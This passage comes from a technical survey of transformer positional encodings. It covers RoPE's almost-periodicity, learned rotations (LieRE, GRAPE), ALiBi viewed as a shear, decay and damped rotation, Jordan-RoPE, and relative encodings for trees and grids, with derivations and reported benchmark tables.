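| Offset t | cos t | cos 0.1t | b(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.990 | 0.955 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.89 |
| 28 | −0.963 | −0.942 | −0.95 |
| 63 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.99 |

At offset 6, the fast pair has almost completed a turn and the slow pair has moved only 34°, so the kernel is nearly back at its maximum. At offset 63, the pairs have made almost exactly ten turns and one turn, respectively. A head with this kernel would therefore give nearly the same logit to a token 63 places back as to the same content at the current position.

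The kernel never quite returns to 1 at a whole-number offset. That would require the fast pair to complete a whole number of turns, and so the offset to be a multiple of 2π, which is impossible for any whole number except 0 because π is irrational. It does get closer and closer, however. At offset 377 the value is 0.99998, and at 7,100 it is above 0.9999999. This behavior, in which the rotations never repeat exactly but come arbitrarily close to repeating, is almost-periodicity. (If positions could be fractions, this particular example would repeat exactly every 20π, or about 62.8, positions. A schedule whose frequencies divide a full turn evenly repeats exactly at whole numbers too.)

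The same happens with any number of frequencies, by a counting argument. Suppose we divide the circle of each of the d/2 pairs into N equal arcs. Each position places every pair in one of its arcs, so there are N^(d/2) possible combinations. Among N^(d/2) + 1 positions, two must share a combination, and the offset between them brings every pair back to within 1/N of a turn from where it started. We can make the return as close as we like by increasing N.

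For a real head with 64 pairs and N = 10, this guarantee requires more than 10^64 positions, far beyond any practical context. All the pairs may return close to their starting angles together sooner than that. If a head relies mainly on a few fast pairs, those pairs do so within an ordinary context, as in the example.

In *Rethinking RoPE*, Liu and Zhou (2025) require different positions to have different rotation matrices. They note that a single rotation is guaranteed to meet this requirement only within one period, and argue that in practice positions stay well inside that range. With the standard schedule, that is true only of the slow pairs. In a context of 4,096 tokens, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn. Strict uniqueness is still easy to satisfy, since even the pair that rotates 1 radian per token never repeats exactly at whole-number positions. But to be useful to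 a model, the matrices for two positions must differ enough to change its attention, and that depends on the speeds of several pairs together.

### Learned rotations on a sequence

RoPE fixes both the planes in which it rotates and the speeds. Several encodings instead let the model learn a rotation of all d coordinates at once. LieRE, for example, learns an entire skew-symmetric generator A, meaning a matrix with Aᵀ = −A, whose exponentials exp(nA) are rotations. In a head with 128 coordinates, A has 8,128 free entries, while RoPE has 64 frequencies. Van de Geijn and colleagues proved that for one-dimensional positions the extra entries add no expressive power, because any such encoding is equivalent to RoPE with learned frequencies.

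The proof finds the planes in which A rotates. The eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are zero or come in imaginary pairs ±ω. Let u and v be the real and imaginary parts of an eigenvector for one such pair. Comparing the two sides of the eigenvalue equation gives Au = −ωv and Av = ωu, so A maps the plane of u and v to itself, and exp(nA) turns that plane by ωn. The vectors u and v are perpendicular and equally long, and the planes can be chosen perpendicular to one another. Together they supply a new set of axes, which become the columns of an orthogonal matrix P. In these axes A takes the form S, with a block ω_m J for each plane, so A = PSPᵀ. The rest is substitution:

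```
exp(nA) = P exp(nS) Pᵀ                      PᵀP = I cancels inside every power
(exp(iA)q)ᵀ(exp(jA)k) = (Pᵀq)ᵀ exp((j−i)S) (Pᵀk)
```

The matrix exp((j−i)S) is the one RoPE would use with frequencies ω_m. The learned matrices can absorb P, as they can any change of basis. Since q = W_Q x, the vector Pᵀq equals (PᵀW_Q)x, and the same holds for the key.

Kogkalidis and colleagues had already made this argument for their algebraic encodings, where the powers of one learned orthogonal matrix W represent the shifts. (Their printed formula multiplies the weights by the block matrix instead of the change of basis, apparently by mistake.) On sequences, their method is therefore a trainable version of RoPE, except that W may contain reflections. They say that learning W directly avoids sending gradients through sines and cosines, which are periodic and can make training unstable, but that RoPE's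 block form needs less memory and no matrix multiplication. Outside sequences, the equivalence can fail because some structures, such as trees, have matrices that don't commute.

The multiplicative family in GRAPE, the framework of Zhang and colleagues, builds its rotations from generators of the form L = abᵀ − baᵀ, where a and b are vectors of length d. The matrix exp(L) rotates the plane containing a and b through an angle s, equal to the area of the parallelogram they span, and leaves every direction perpendicular to that plane unchanged. It has a short closed form:

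exp(L) = I + (sin s / s)·L + ((1 − cos s) / s²)·L²

Applying this to a vector takes a few dot products, so the number of operations grows in proportion to d, whereas exponentiating LieRE's dense matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. GRAPE rotates more than one plane by adding several such generators together. If the planes are the usual coordinate pairs and the speeds follow the usual schedule, the result is exactly RoPE.

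The planes may also overlap, in which case the separate generators don't commute. Their sum is still one skew-symmetric matrix, so the proof above applies to it. Zhang and colleagues say that learned planes and overlapping ones "strictly extend" RoPE's geometry, which is true of the set of rotation matrices. But they concede in an appendix that when rotations don't depend on the tokens, their expressive power comes entirely from the angles. This fits their benchmark scores, where the more general rotations brought no clear gain over RoPE.

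Models with equal expressive power can still train to different results. Common optimizers such as Adam adjust each coordinate separately, so a change of basis can alter the course of training. The absorption step also requires that nothing come between the learned matrix and the rotation. Many models first rescale each query and key to a standard length. This doesn't affect the absorption, because P preserves lengths, but some models also learn a separate scale for every coordinate, and the effect of those scales depends on the basis. Any advantage of learned planes would have to come from details like these or from the learned frequencies, since the planes themselves don't let attention compute any new function of the offset.

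### Does rotation make attention decay with distance?

Su and colleagues claimed that with the standard schedule the dot product decays as the offset grows, and saw this as desirable because distant words should have less connection. Their evidence is an upper bound. Write each pair of the query and key as a complex number, let h_m be the query's m-th number times the conjugate of the key's, and let S_m be the sum of the first m rotation factors e^(iω_r t), where i is the imaginary unit. Rearranging the sum shows that the size of the logit is at most

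max_m |h_(m+1) − h_m| · Σ_m |S_m|

where the h after the last pair counts as zero. They plotted the average of |S_m| for offsets up to about 250, and it falls from around 20 to around 8.

The logit need not fall when its upper bound does, and this bound is very loose. If all the h_m equal 1, the logit can't exceed d/2, the number of pairs, at any offset. The largest difference is also 1, because of the final zero, so the bound is d/2 times the plotted average. Throughout the plotted range, this makes the bound at least about eight times larger than the d/2 limit, which doesn't depend on any decay.

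The kernel itself does show the claimed decay when the query and key point the same way in every pair. All the phases are then zero, so every cosine starts at its maximum. As the offset grows, the cosines of the fast pairs drop first and those of the slower pairs follow. If the amplitudes are equal and we treat the frequency schedule as continuous, the average cosine drops from 1 at offset 0 to about 0.44 at offset 100 and 0.19 at offset 1,000. The exact average fluctuates around these values.

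It depends on the phases, however, which come from the query and key. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) proves that for any query and any chosen distance r, some key gives the highest attention weight at that distance. The proof rotates each pair of the key's coordinates in advance so that RoPE aligns it with the query at offset r. In the two-frequency example, choosing r = 28 changes the kernel to b(t − 28), and the logit is then −0.95 at offset 0 and 1 at offset 28. Trained models do use RoPE to build heads that attend to a fixed relative position.

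Barbero and colleagues also proved that when queries and keys are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected logit is zero at every distance. This result alone doesn't establish whether logits decay with distance, because the expected logit would also be zero under an encoding that did decay, such as multiplication by e^(−γt). The variance of the logits distinguishes the two cases. Under a rotation it is d at every offset, since rotating a normal vector doesn't change its distribution, while under the decaying encoding it would shrink toward zero. Their simulation shows no decline for random vectors and some decline for vectors whose entries are all ones.

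A narrower version of the claim holds despite these objections. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) reports that a model's preference for similar tokens over random ones shrinks with distance. This follows from the kernel. If the key is a noisy copy of the query, the noise averages out and the expected logit is the zero-phase sum of cosines. The expected logit for an unrelated key is zero, and the gap between the two decays with distance. Here decay is a drawback, because it makes a relevant but distant token harder to pick out. The paper derives a minimum base for any desired context length, and finds that a model with a smaller base can keep low perplexity while losing the ability to retrieve distant information.

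Even this version of the decay can hold only over a limited range of offsets, because the sum of cosines is almost periodic. It comes arbitrarily close to its starting value again and again, so it cannot tend to zero. Within that range, the phases may still counteract the decay. Shen, Yin and colleagues suggest in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* that decay fails beyond the training length because many query and key pairs are at obtuse angles. Such a pair contributes a negative amount at offset 0, and rotating it far enough raises that contribution, so increasing the distance can strengthen attention to the token.

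## ALiBi, decay and polynomial encodings as non-rotating representations

RoPE preserves the length of every query and key. The other translation-invariant encodings shear, shrink or stretch these vectors as the position changes. ALiBi's penalty comes from a shear, many linear-attention models use decay, and some encodings combine shear or decay with rotation.

### ALiBi's penalty from a shear

ALiBi's logit at offset t = i − j is

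ℓ = q·k/√d − m·t

where the slope m is a positive number that stays fixed for each head. The penalty doesn't involve q or k, so to write the logit in the form qᵀA(t)k, we need to give the query and the key two extra coordinates each.

A Jordan block of size 2 with eigenvalue 0 generates the shear S(t), with rows (1, t) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues of S(t) are 1, so it is unipotent, and S(s)S(t) = S(s + t). The Jane Street essay compares the shear to a hockey puck sliding without friction, whose position x and velocity v become x + vt and v after time t.

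Append (−m, 0) to the query and (0, 1) to the key. The shear turns the key's pair into (t, 1), and its dot product with (−m, 0) is −mt. The original d coordinates keep the identity matrix and contribute q·k as before. (Attention divides the whole dot product by √d, while Press and colleagues add the penalty after that division, so an exact match needs −m√d in place of −m.)

To apply this separately to the query and the key, multiply the key's pair by S(−j) and the query's by the transpose of S(i). With a slope of ½, a query at position 7 and a key at position 4, this gives

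```
key:      S(−4) (0, 1)    =  (−4, 1)
query:    S(7)ᵀ (−½, 0)   =  (−½, −3.5)
product:  2 − 3.5         =  −1.5  =  −½ × 3
```

At positions 107 and 104, the pairs are (−½, −53.5) and (−104, 1), and the product is 52 − 53.5, which is again −1.5.

A penalty that ignores content needs two extra coordinates, one for a constant in the query and one for a different constant in the key, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their work on GRAPE. If the two constants shared a single coordinate, its factor would be exponential in t instead of linear.

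### Why one side needs the inverse transpose

The query's matrix must be the inverse transpose of the key's, so that the two cancel when both tokens move by the same number of places. RoPE can use one matrix for both sides because a rotation is its own inverse transpose, but a shear is not. If we used S(7) on the query's pair and S(4) on the key's in the example above, the product would be (−½, 0)·(4, 1) = −2, but at positions 107 and 104, which are still three places apart, it would be −52.

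The two distortions cancel in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the numbers first. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the shear S(1000) stretches one direction and shrinks another, each by a factor of about 1,000. In the example, moving the tokens to positions 10,007 and 10,004 gives the pairs (−½, −5,003.5) and (−10,004, 1). The common 16-bit floating-point format rounds these to (−½, −5,004) and (−10,000, 1), so their product is −4 instead of −1.5. Zhang, whose Jordan-RoPE has the same problem, suggests counting positions from the middle of the current window, which keeps the numbers smaller without changing the offsets.

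Nobody needs to run ALiBi this way in practice. Press and colleagues add the penalties to the causal mask, which the program adds to the logits anyway, so ALiBi needs no extra operations. Puranik calls the version with a shear "admittedly impractical", and Zhang avoids describing the usual implementation as a linear action on queries and keys. Calling ALiBi a group representation therefore means that some representation produces the same logits. This places ALiBi next to RoPE in the classification, but doesn't explain why the penalty works well. The shear acts only on the added constants and leaves the content of the query and key unchanged.

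### Additive GRAPE

The additive half of GRAPE (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) starts from ALiBi's shear and lets the slope depend on the tokens. In GRAPE-A-QK, the slope is the sum of two positive numbers, one computed from the query and one from the key. For any given query and key, the penalty is still proportional to the offset. The shear can stay fixed because these numbers can replace the constants in the extra coordinates.

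In a second version, GRAPE-AP, every token after the key, up to and including the query, contributes to the penalty, and the size of each contribution depends on both that token and the query. The same query and key at the same offset can then have different logits, so GRAPE-AP is not a relative encoding in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it relaxes the group law. If the contributions don't depend on the query, GRAPE-AP becomes the Forgetting Transformer, in which each token sets how strongly the model discounts the text before it.

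Zhang and colleagues tested the additive versions in the same experiments as GRAPE's rotations, using the Llama architecture and a context of 4,096 tokens. The table shows average percent accuracy over the seven benchmarks. The models in the last two columns also used KV-shift, a modification of keys and values taken from the Forgetting Transformer.

| Encoding | 353M | 770M | 353M, KV-shift | 770M, KV-shift |
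|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 51.73 | 55.76 | 52.89 | 55.32 |
| ALiBi | 52.87 | 56.44 | 53.18 | 56.92 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 52.96 | 56.30 | 53.32 | 57.09 |
| GRAPE-A-QK | 53.00 | – | – | – |
| GRAPE-AP | 53.25 | 56.91 | 53.46 | 56.86 |

The additive encodings beat RoPE in every column, but their order among themselves is much less certain. GRAPE-AP leads in three columns and trails both ALiBi and the Forgetting Transformer in the fourth. KV-shift raised RoPE's average by 1.2 points at the smaller model size and lowered it by 0.4 at the larger, so differences of a few tenths of a point may well be noise. The conference poster, *GRAPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists the KV-shift scores only for the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the models beyond the training length, so these results don't measure length generalization.

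### How far back an ALiBi head sees

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which turns ALiBi's subtraction into a multiplication:

exp(q·k/√d − mt) = exp(q·k/√d) · e^(−mt)

Each step back therefore multiplies a token's weight by e^(−m), before normalization. If all the tokens match the query equally well and the text is long, the nearest W tokens, counting the current one, receive a fraction 1 − e^(−mW) of the attention. This fraction reaches 99% at W = ln(100)/m, or about 4.6/m.

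A distant token can still receive a large share of the attention if it matches the query much better than the others. To get half of the total weight from t places back, its logit before the penalty must exceed theirs by about mt − ln(1 − e^(−m)). The table shows the results of both formulas for the slopes that Press and colleagues use for eight heads.

| Slope | Nearest tokens holding 99% of the weight | Advantage needed for half the weight at offset 1,000 |
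|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 501 |
| 1/4 | 19 | 252 |
| 1/8 | 37 | 127 |
| 1/16 | 74 | 65 |
| 1/32 | 148 | 35 |
| 1/64 | 295 | 20 |
| 1/128 | 590 | 13 |
| 1/256 | 1,179 | 9 |

The first few heads give effectively no attention to a token 1,000 places back. The last two or three can attend to it if its key matches the query well. In *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context*, Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) plotted the attention of a trained eight-head model with these slopes and found the same pattern, with attention windows that widen from head to head as the slope falls.

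Information can also travel further than one head's window by passing through several layers. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) measured this reach in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, using 12-layer models trained on 512 tokens. They computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input token, then counted how many recent tokens accounted for 99% of the total. With ALiBi's usual slopes, the count was 2,048, the full length of the test input. With every slope eight times steeper, it was 768. The shallowest of these steeper slopes is 1/32, which gives a window of 148 tokens per layer, so 12 layers could in principle reach back almost 1,800 tokens, but most of the influence fades well before that.

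Steeper slopes narrow the window each head attends to, which reduces the influence of unfamiliar distances but also excludes useful context. When Chi and colleagues gave every head a slope of 1/4, perplexity was 6.65 at the training length and 7.08 at 8,192 tokens. With a slope of 1/256, it was 5.70 at the training length and 96 at 8,192 tokens. Press and colleagues first tried to learn the slopes, but the resulting models didn't do well on longer inputs. They then tried about ten sets of slopes by hand before picking their mixture.

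### A linear kernel peaks at an end

With content held fixed, ALiBi's positional kernel is a straight line. On the visible offsets from 0 to T, any linear function f satisfies

f(t) = (1 − t/T)·f(0) + (t/T)·f(T)

ALiBi's bias is linear in distance, so over any range of distances it is largest at one of the two ends. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so among equally good matches, an ALiBi head gives the most weight to the nearest token, while a head with a negative slope would give the most weight to the farthest.

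A head therefore can't use ALiBi alone to pick the token five places back over the tokens on either side of it. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head can do this with RoPE. An ALiBi model has to do it indirectly, for instance by using the causal mask in earlier layers to write positional information into the tokens' vectors.

Larger Jordan blocks allow the positional term to peak at a nonzero offset. A block of size 3 with eigenvalue 0 gives the functions 1, t and t², which can be combined into −t² + 10t − 25 = −(t − 5)², with a peak at offset t = 5. A block of size 2 with eigenvalue −γ gives t·e^(−γt), which peaks at t = 1/γ.

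### Decay and damped rotation

A decaying encoding multiplies the dot product at offset t by e^(−γt). Its effect depends on whether a softmax follows. Suppose γ = 0.01. A well-matched key's logit falls from 5 at offset 0 to 0.03 at offset 500. A badly matched key's logit rises from −5 to −0.03 over the same distance, so its weight before normalization rises from 0.007 to 0.97. Inside a softmax, decay therefore gives distant tokens nearly equal weights without suppressing them.

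Linear attention has no softmax, so e^(−γt) multiplies the attention weight directly. ALiBi's penalty scales the weight after the softmax in the same way, with m in place of γ. A shear before the softmax and a decay without one therefore have much the same effect, although they come from different generators.

RetNet takes the second route, and it arrives at damped rotation from a recurrence. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, start from a state vector s that the model updates at every token by s_n = As_(n−1) + k_n v_n, taking the value v_n to be a single number. The output is q_n·s_n. Unrolling the recurrence gives

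output at n = Σ_m (q_nᵀ A^(n−m) k_m) v_m

with the sum running over all m up to n. The powers of A are a representation of shifts. The derivation assumes that A is diagonalizable, which excludes polynomial terms. The learned matrices absorb the change of basis, and each eigenvalue contributes a rotation and a decay. RetNet then simplifies this to a single decay rate per head. In the language models of that paper, the factor per token ranges from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, so a token's contribution drops to 1% after about 145 tokens in the fastest head and 2,360 in the slowest.

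RetNet models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters had perplexity comparable to that of ordinary transformers, and slightly better above 2 billion. RetNet also differs from a transformer in its gates, normalization and lack of softmax, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the encoding alone.

An earlier encoding by the same researchers, xPos, combines damped rotation with softmax attention. *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2022) attributes RoPE's failure on long inputs to kernels that oscillate at large offsets. xPos scales each rotating pair by ζ^i in a query at position i and by ζ^(−j) in a key at position j. When the query and key are aligned, the pair contributes ζ^t cos ωt, where t = i − j. Faster-rotating pairs decay more strongly. In models trained on 1,024 tokens, validation perplexity was 17.74 with RoPE, 17.54 with xPos, and 33.68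 with the decay but no rotation. The last result fits the argument that decay inside a softmax is a poor source of positional information.

On longer texts, xPos outperforms RoPE, but by less than the paper's main table suggests. That table lists perplexities at 4,096 tokens of 20.73 for xPos and 294.45 for RoPE. A later table shows that only the xPos model used windowed attention at test time, which restricts each token to its own block of 512 tokens and the previous block. RoPE scored 25.65 when it used the window too. xPos scored 28.43 without the window, which is far better than RoPE's 294.45 but worse than ALiBi's 24.26.

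### Jordan-RoPE: distance and phase in one block

Jordan-RoPE fills the last row of the classification. Zhang puts a damped rotation on the diagonal of a Jordan block, and a coupling of strength η above it. The smallest such block acts on four real coordinates:

```
A(t) = e^(−γt) ·  [ R(ωt)   ηt·R(ωt) ]
                  [   0        R(ωt) ]
```

The available kernel functions are e^(−γt) cos ωt and e^(−γt) sin ωt, and each of these multiplied by t. Larger blocks add the same functions multiplied by t², t³ and so on. If an encoding has rotation and shear in separate blocks, its logit can contain t and cos ωt, but not their product. For example, with a rotation of 30° per token, a·t + b·cos ωt oscillates around a sloping line with a period of 12 tokens and a constant amplitude, whereas the amplitude of t·cos ωt grows with distance.

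RoPE can approximate the product t·sin ωt over a limited range. For a small ε, the difference between cos((ω + ε)t) and cos ωt is about −εt·sin ωt, so two nearby frequencies with large opposite amplitudes produce nearly the same kernel while εt is small. The Jordan block produces it exactly, but needs four coordinates per frequency where RoPE needs two.

Because t·cos ωt grows without limit, Zhang also tests two versions that limit this growth. The scaled version divides both the decay rate and the coupling by the training length L, so the decay becomes e^(−ct/L). This version is still a true representation. The stabilized version replaces the growing distance in the coupling with a bounded function of position. This breaks the group law, and when the model transforms queries and keys separately, the logit can depend on absolute position.

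The synthetic task was designed to suit the encoding. A model reads random bits followed by a query token, and must output the sign of a sum in which the bit at offset t has weight (t/L)·cos ωt. Zhang trained on length 1,024 and tested at 8,192, with three random seeds. A second experiment used the same lengths for byte-level language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Chance performance is 0.5 in the first column, and lower is better in the second.

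| Encoding | Synthetic accuracy at 8,192 | WikiText loss at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.781 | 2.322 |
| Damped RoPE | 0.865 | 1.884 |
| ALiBi | – | 1.932 |
| RoPE plus ALiBi | 0.531 | 1.796 |
| Separate rotation and shear | 0.500 | 2.578 |
| Jordan-RoPE, stabilized | 0.906 | 1.903 |
| Jordan-RoPE, scaled, c = 0.1 | 0.865 | 1.907 |
| Jordan-RoPE, scaled, c = 1 | 0.521 | 1.869 |

The stabilized version has the best synthetic score, but its lead over damped RoPE is smaller than the spread between seeds (about 0.05 for each). The model with separate blocks reached only 0.594 even at the training length, so it mostly failed to learn the task.

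The two encodings with the lowest loss on WikiText, RoPE plus ALiBi and Jordan-RoPE with strong damping (c = 1), were both close to chance on the synthetic task. The Jordan-RoPE models trained on text hardly used the coupling, with an average η of about 0.001 to 0.002. Starting training with a larger η raised the loss, to as much as 2.275. The improvement on text seems to have come from the decay.

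Zhang found a small gain from combining larger blocks with ALiBi. In a smaller model, this lowered the loss from 2.004 for RoPE plus ALiBi to 1.976. But the Jordan-RoPE model was also damped, and Zhang didn't compare it with damped RoPE plus ALiBi, so the gain may not come from the polynomial terms.

Among natural data, Jordan-RoPE did best on music. Zhang trained small models on 256-token excerpts from four collections, converted to bytes, and tested them at 2,048 tokens with five seeds. On MusicNet, a set of classical recordings, a scaled block with terms up to t² had a loss of 3.59, against 4.12 for damped RoPE and 4.70 for separate blocks. Jordan-RoPE also came first on MAESTRO, a set of piano performances, though Zhang calls this a weak signal. Damped RoPE won on a third collection, and separate blocks won on a mixture of audio and piano data. The sweep selected different settings for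 the two winning Jordan-RoPE models, and a family with more settings to choose from has more chances to win.

The MusicNet model also shows the effect of the inverse transpose. Between positions 0 and 2,047, the encoded keys grew about 206-fold, while the encoded queries shrank to about 1% of their initial length. Zhang warns that such a range could make it harder to store the keys at low precision, as many systems do to save memory.

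## Grids, trees and camera poses, and groups whose elements do not commute

Positions in a text lie on a line, but an image patch has two coordinates, a tree node has a path from the root, and a camera has a location and an orientation. Group representations can encode all of these. Shifts along a line or a grid commute, but steps through a tree and camera movements generally don't.

### From a domain to matrices

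Kogkalidis and colleagues' algebraic encodings assign an orthogonal matrix to each elementary step of a domain. The matrix for a longer path is the product of the matrices for its steps, and the matrix for the reverse path is the transpose. If two paths lead to the same place, their matrices must be equal. In a benzene ring, for example, six steps from one carbon atom to the next lead back to the start, so the step's matrix W must satisfy W^6 = I, as rotations by multiples of 60° do.

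On a grid, a step down and a step right commute, so the matrices that represent them must commute too. Kogkalidis and colleagues ensure this by splitting each query and key into two halves. Powers of a matrix H act on the first half to encode vertical position, and powers of a matrix W act on the second half to encode horizontal position. The relative matrix from (3, 0) to (1, 3) applies H^(−2) to the first half and W^3 to the second.

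In a binary tree, the elementary steps are "take branch 1" and "take branch 2", with matrices W₁ and W₂. The node reached by branch 2 and then branch 1, called 21, has the matrix W₂W₁, and node 12 has W₁W₂, which must be different. A small example uses 90° rotations in three dimensions, with W₁ turning about the third axis and W₂ about the first:

```
W₁              W₂              W₁W₂ (node 12)    W₂W₁ (node 21)
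0  −1   0       1   0   0       0   0   1         0  −1   0
1   0   0       0   0  −1       1   0   0         0   0  −1
0   0   1       0   1   0       0   1   0         1   0   0
```

The path from node 21 to node 12 goes up two levels and then down two. Its matrix is (W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₁W₂), the product of the starting node's transposed matrix and the destination node's matrix. This product has rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0), so it differs from the identity, which represents staying in place.

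These two rotations can produce only 24 different matrices, the rotations of a cube. A complete binary tree with four levels below the root has 31 nodes, so some of them must share a matrix. Other angles can give every node its own matrix, but the number of nodes doubles at each level, so the matrices become harder to tell apart. *MapFormer* (2025) makes a similar point about family trees, which rotations can encode accurately only to a finite depth.

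Kogkalidis and colleagues ran 13 tests, eight of them on binary trees. A model had to copy a tree, rearrange it or evaluate an expression stored in it, and write the result either level by level (breadth-first) or branch by branch (depth-first). The table gives the perplexities for two of these tests; a perfect perplexity is 1. Tree-SQ is an earlier encoding designed for trees.

| Encoding | Copy, depth-first | Rotate, breadth-first |
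|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 7.02 | 7.77 |
| Sinusoidal | 5.68 | 6.93 |
| RoPE, fixed frequencies | 2.46 | 4.58 |
| RoPE, learned frequencies | 1.70 | 4.07 |
| Algebraic, treating the tree as a sequence | 1.63 | 2.95 |
| Tree-SQ | 1.07 | 2.60 |
| Algebraic, using the tree | 1.00 | 1.05 |

Using the tree structure helped considerably here, but it didn't help with breadth-first copying, where several sequence encodings did better. This is presumably because a model can copy a list of nodes without knowing how they are connected.

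The grid structure mattered much less on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. When the matrices started from RoPE's frequencies, the grid encoding reached 94.67% accuracy after 300 passes through the training data, and an encoding that treated the image as one long row of patches reached 94.59%. When the matrices started near the identity instead, the grid encoding reached 94.48%, but the row encoding reached only 91.09%. Kogkalidis and colleagues also scaled the logits to favor nearby tokens when they used their own encodings, so their lead over other encodings may not come entirely from the matrices.

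### Relative encodings without commuting matrices

The tree encoding is relative even though its matrices don't commute. Let A be a representation by orthogonal matrices, and place the query at position g and the key at position h. The logit is

qᵀA(g)ᵀA(h)k = qᵀA(g⁻¹h)k

because the transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse and A respects the group operation. The element g⁻¹h is the path from the query to the key, which takes over the role of the offset. The derivation never changes the order of two factors, so it doesn't require them to commute.

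For example, suppose we hang the whole tree from branch 1 of a larger tree. Nodes 21 and 12 become 121 and 112, and both of their matrices gain a factor W₁ on the left. The relative matrix stays the same:

(W₁W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₁W₁W₂) = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₁ᵀW₁W₁W₂ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₁W₂

LieRE is not a relative encoding on images, because its matrices don't form a representation of the plane. *LieRE* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2024) gives a patch at position (x, y) the matrix exp(xA + yB), where A and B are learned skew-symmetric matrices. Moving right and then up leads to the same place as moving up and then right, so any representation of the plane must use commuting matrices. If A and B don't commute, exp(xA + yB) isn't a representation.

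The rotations from the tree example show the effect on a logit. Suppose exp(A) = W₁ and exp(B) = W₂, and the query and key are both the vector (0, 1, 0). With the query at position (0, 0) and the key one step to the right at (1, 0), the key rotates to (−1, 0, 0) and the logit is 0. If both tokens move up one step, the query at (0, 1) rotates to (0, 0, 1), and the key at (1, 1) rotates to about (−0.56, −0.61, 0.56). The logit is now 0.56, although the offset hasn't changed.

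The Baker–Campbell–Hausdorff formula, which expresses a product of two matrix exponentials as a single exponential, identifies the source of this change. For a query at (x, y) and a key at (x′, y′), it gives

exp(−xA − yB)·exp(x′A + y′B) = exp((x′−x)A + (y′−y)B − ½(xy′ − yx′)(AB − BA) + …)

The first two terms in the exponent depend only on the offset. The next term contains xy′ − yx′, the signed area of the parallelogram spanned by the two position vectors. This area can keep growing as the tokens move away from the origin with their offset fixed. The term vanishes when A and B commute. It also vanishes when all positions lie on one line through the origin, so LieRE is relative on sequences. *Spatially Informed and Direction Sensitive Representation Learning for Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why rotary encodings in several dimensions need commuting generators.

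Ostmeier and colleagues deliberately gave up the exact relative property for more capacity. They note that the property holds approximately when the matrices are close together. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *LieRE* accordingly describes a model that can use both absolute and relative positions.

### What relative encodings of a grid require

If an encoding of the plane is a smooth representation, its matrices for horizontal shifts have the form exp(sA), and those for vertical shifts have the form exp(tB). Since the shifts commute, exp(sA)exp(tB) = exp(tB)exp(sA) for all s and t. Differentiating once in s and once in t, then setting both to zero, gives AB = BA, so the generators A and B must commute. Conversely, any two commuting matrices A and B generate such a representation, because exp(sA)exp(tB) = exp(sA + tB) when AB = BA.

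Several papers prove versions of this result under different assumptions. *Learning the RoPEs*, which introduces an encoding called STRING, assumes that the query and key use the same matrix R(p), that R(p)ᵀR(p′) = R(p′ − p), that R varies smoothly and that R(0) = I. It follows that every such encoding is the exponential of a combination of commuting skew-symmetric generators. The paper calls STRING the most general translation-invariant encoding that uses matrix multiplication, but acknowledges in the proof that the assumed equation is sufficient but not necessary for translation invariance. For instance, using separate matrices for queries and keys also allows decay along either axis, as long as the generators commute.

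*ComRoPE* (2025) considers a narrower class, matrices of LieRE's form exp(xA + yB), and proves that they give a relative encoding if and only if the generators A and B commute. Two randomly chosen matrices almost never commute, so training must enforce this condition. ComRoPE does this either by giving each axis its own blocks of coordinates or by making the generators multiples of one another within each block.

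Liu and Zhou also assume the exponential form. They require different positions to have different matrices, and conclude that the generators must be linearly independent. For even d, a set of linearly independent, commuting skew-symmetric matrices of size d can have at most d/2 members, the dimension of a maximal abelian subalgebra. Encoding N spatial dimensions this way therefore takes at least 2N coordinates, four for an image and six for a volume.

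When skew-symmetric generators commute, one change of axes splits all their rotations into rotations of separate planes. The learned query and key matrices can absorb this change of axes, as they can for sequences. Each plane then has two frequencies, ω_x and ω_y, and turns by the angle ω_x·x + ω_y·y at position (x, y). This encoding is Mixed RoPE, from *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024). Van de Geijn and colleagues proved that every version of LieRE with commuting generators is equivalent to Mixed RoPE.

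The more common Axial RoPE is the special case in which one of the two frequencies is zero in every plane. For a fixed query and key, its logit is then a sum f(Δx) + g(Δy), where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical offsets. Any such sum satisfies

[f(0) + g(0)] + [f(1) + g(1)] = [f(0) + g(1)] + [f(1) + g(0)]

The scores for the offsets (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same sum as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the encoding can't give both offsets on the diagonal higher scores than both of the others. A single plane of Mixed RoPE contributes cos(ω_xΔx + ω_yΔy + φ), where φ is the angle set by the query and key. This function forms stripes that can run in any direction.

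Liu and Zhou object that Mixed RoPE rotates the same plane for both coordinates, so different positions may share a matrix. This is true with one plane, because all positions on the line ω_x·x + ω_y·y = c rotate the plane by the same angle. Adding a second plane whose lines of equal angle run in another direction makes the generators independent again, and an attention head usually has dozens of planes. Liu and Zhou acknowledge that more coordinates mitigate the problem.

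STRING is Mixed RoPE in a different set of axes, so it shouldn't be able to compute anything new in ordinary attention. But it scored slightly higher on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Learning the RoPEs* reports accuracies of 80.86% for Mixed RoPE and 81.09% and 81.22% for two versions of STRING, and attributes the gains to learning the change of axes explicitly.

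### Does an image model need a relative encoding?

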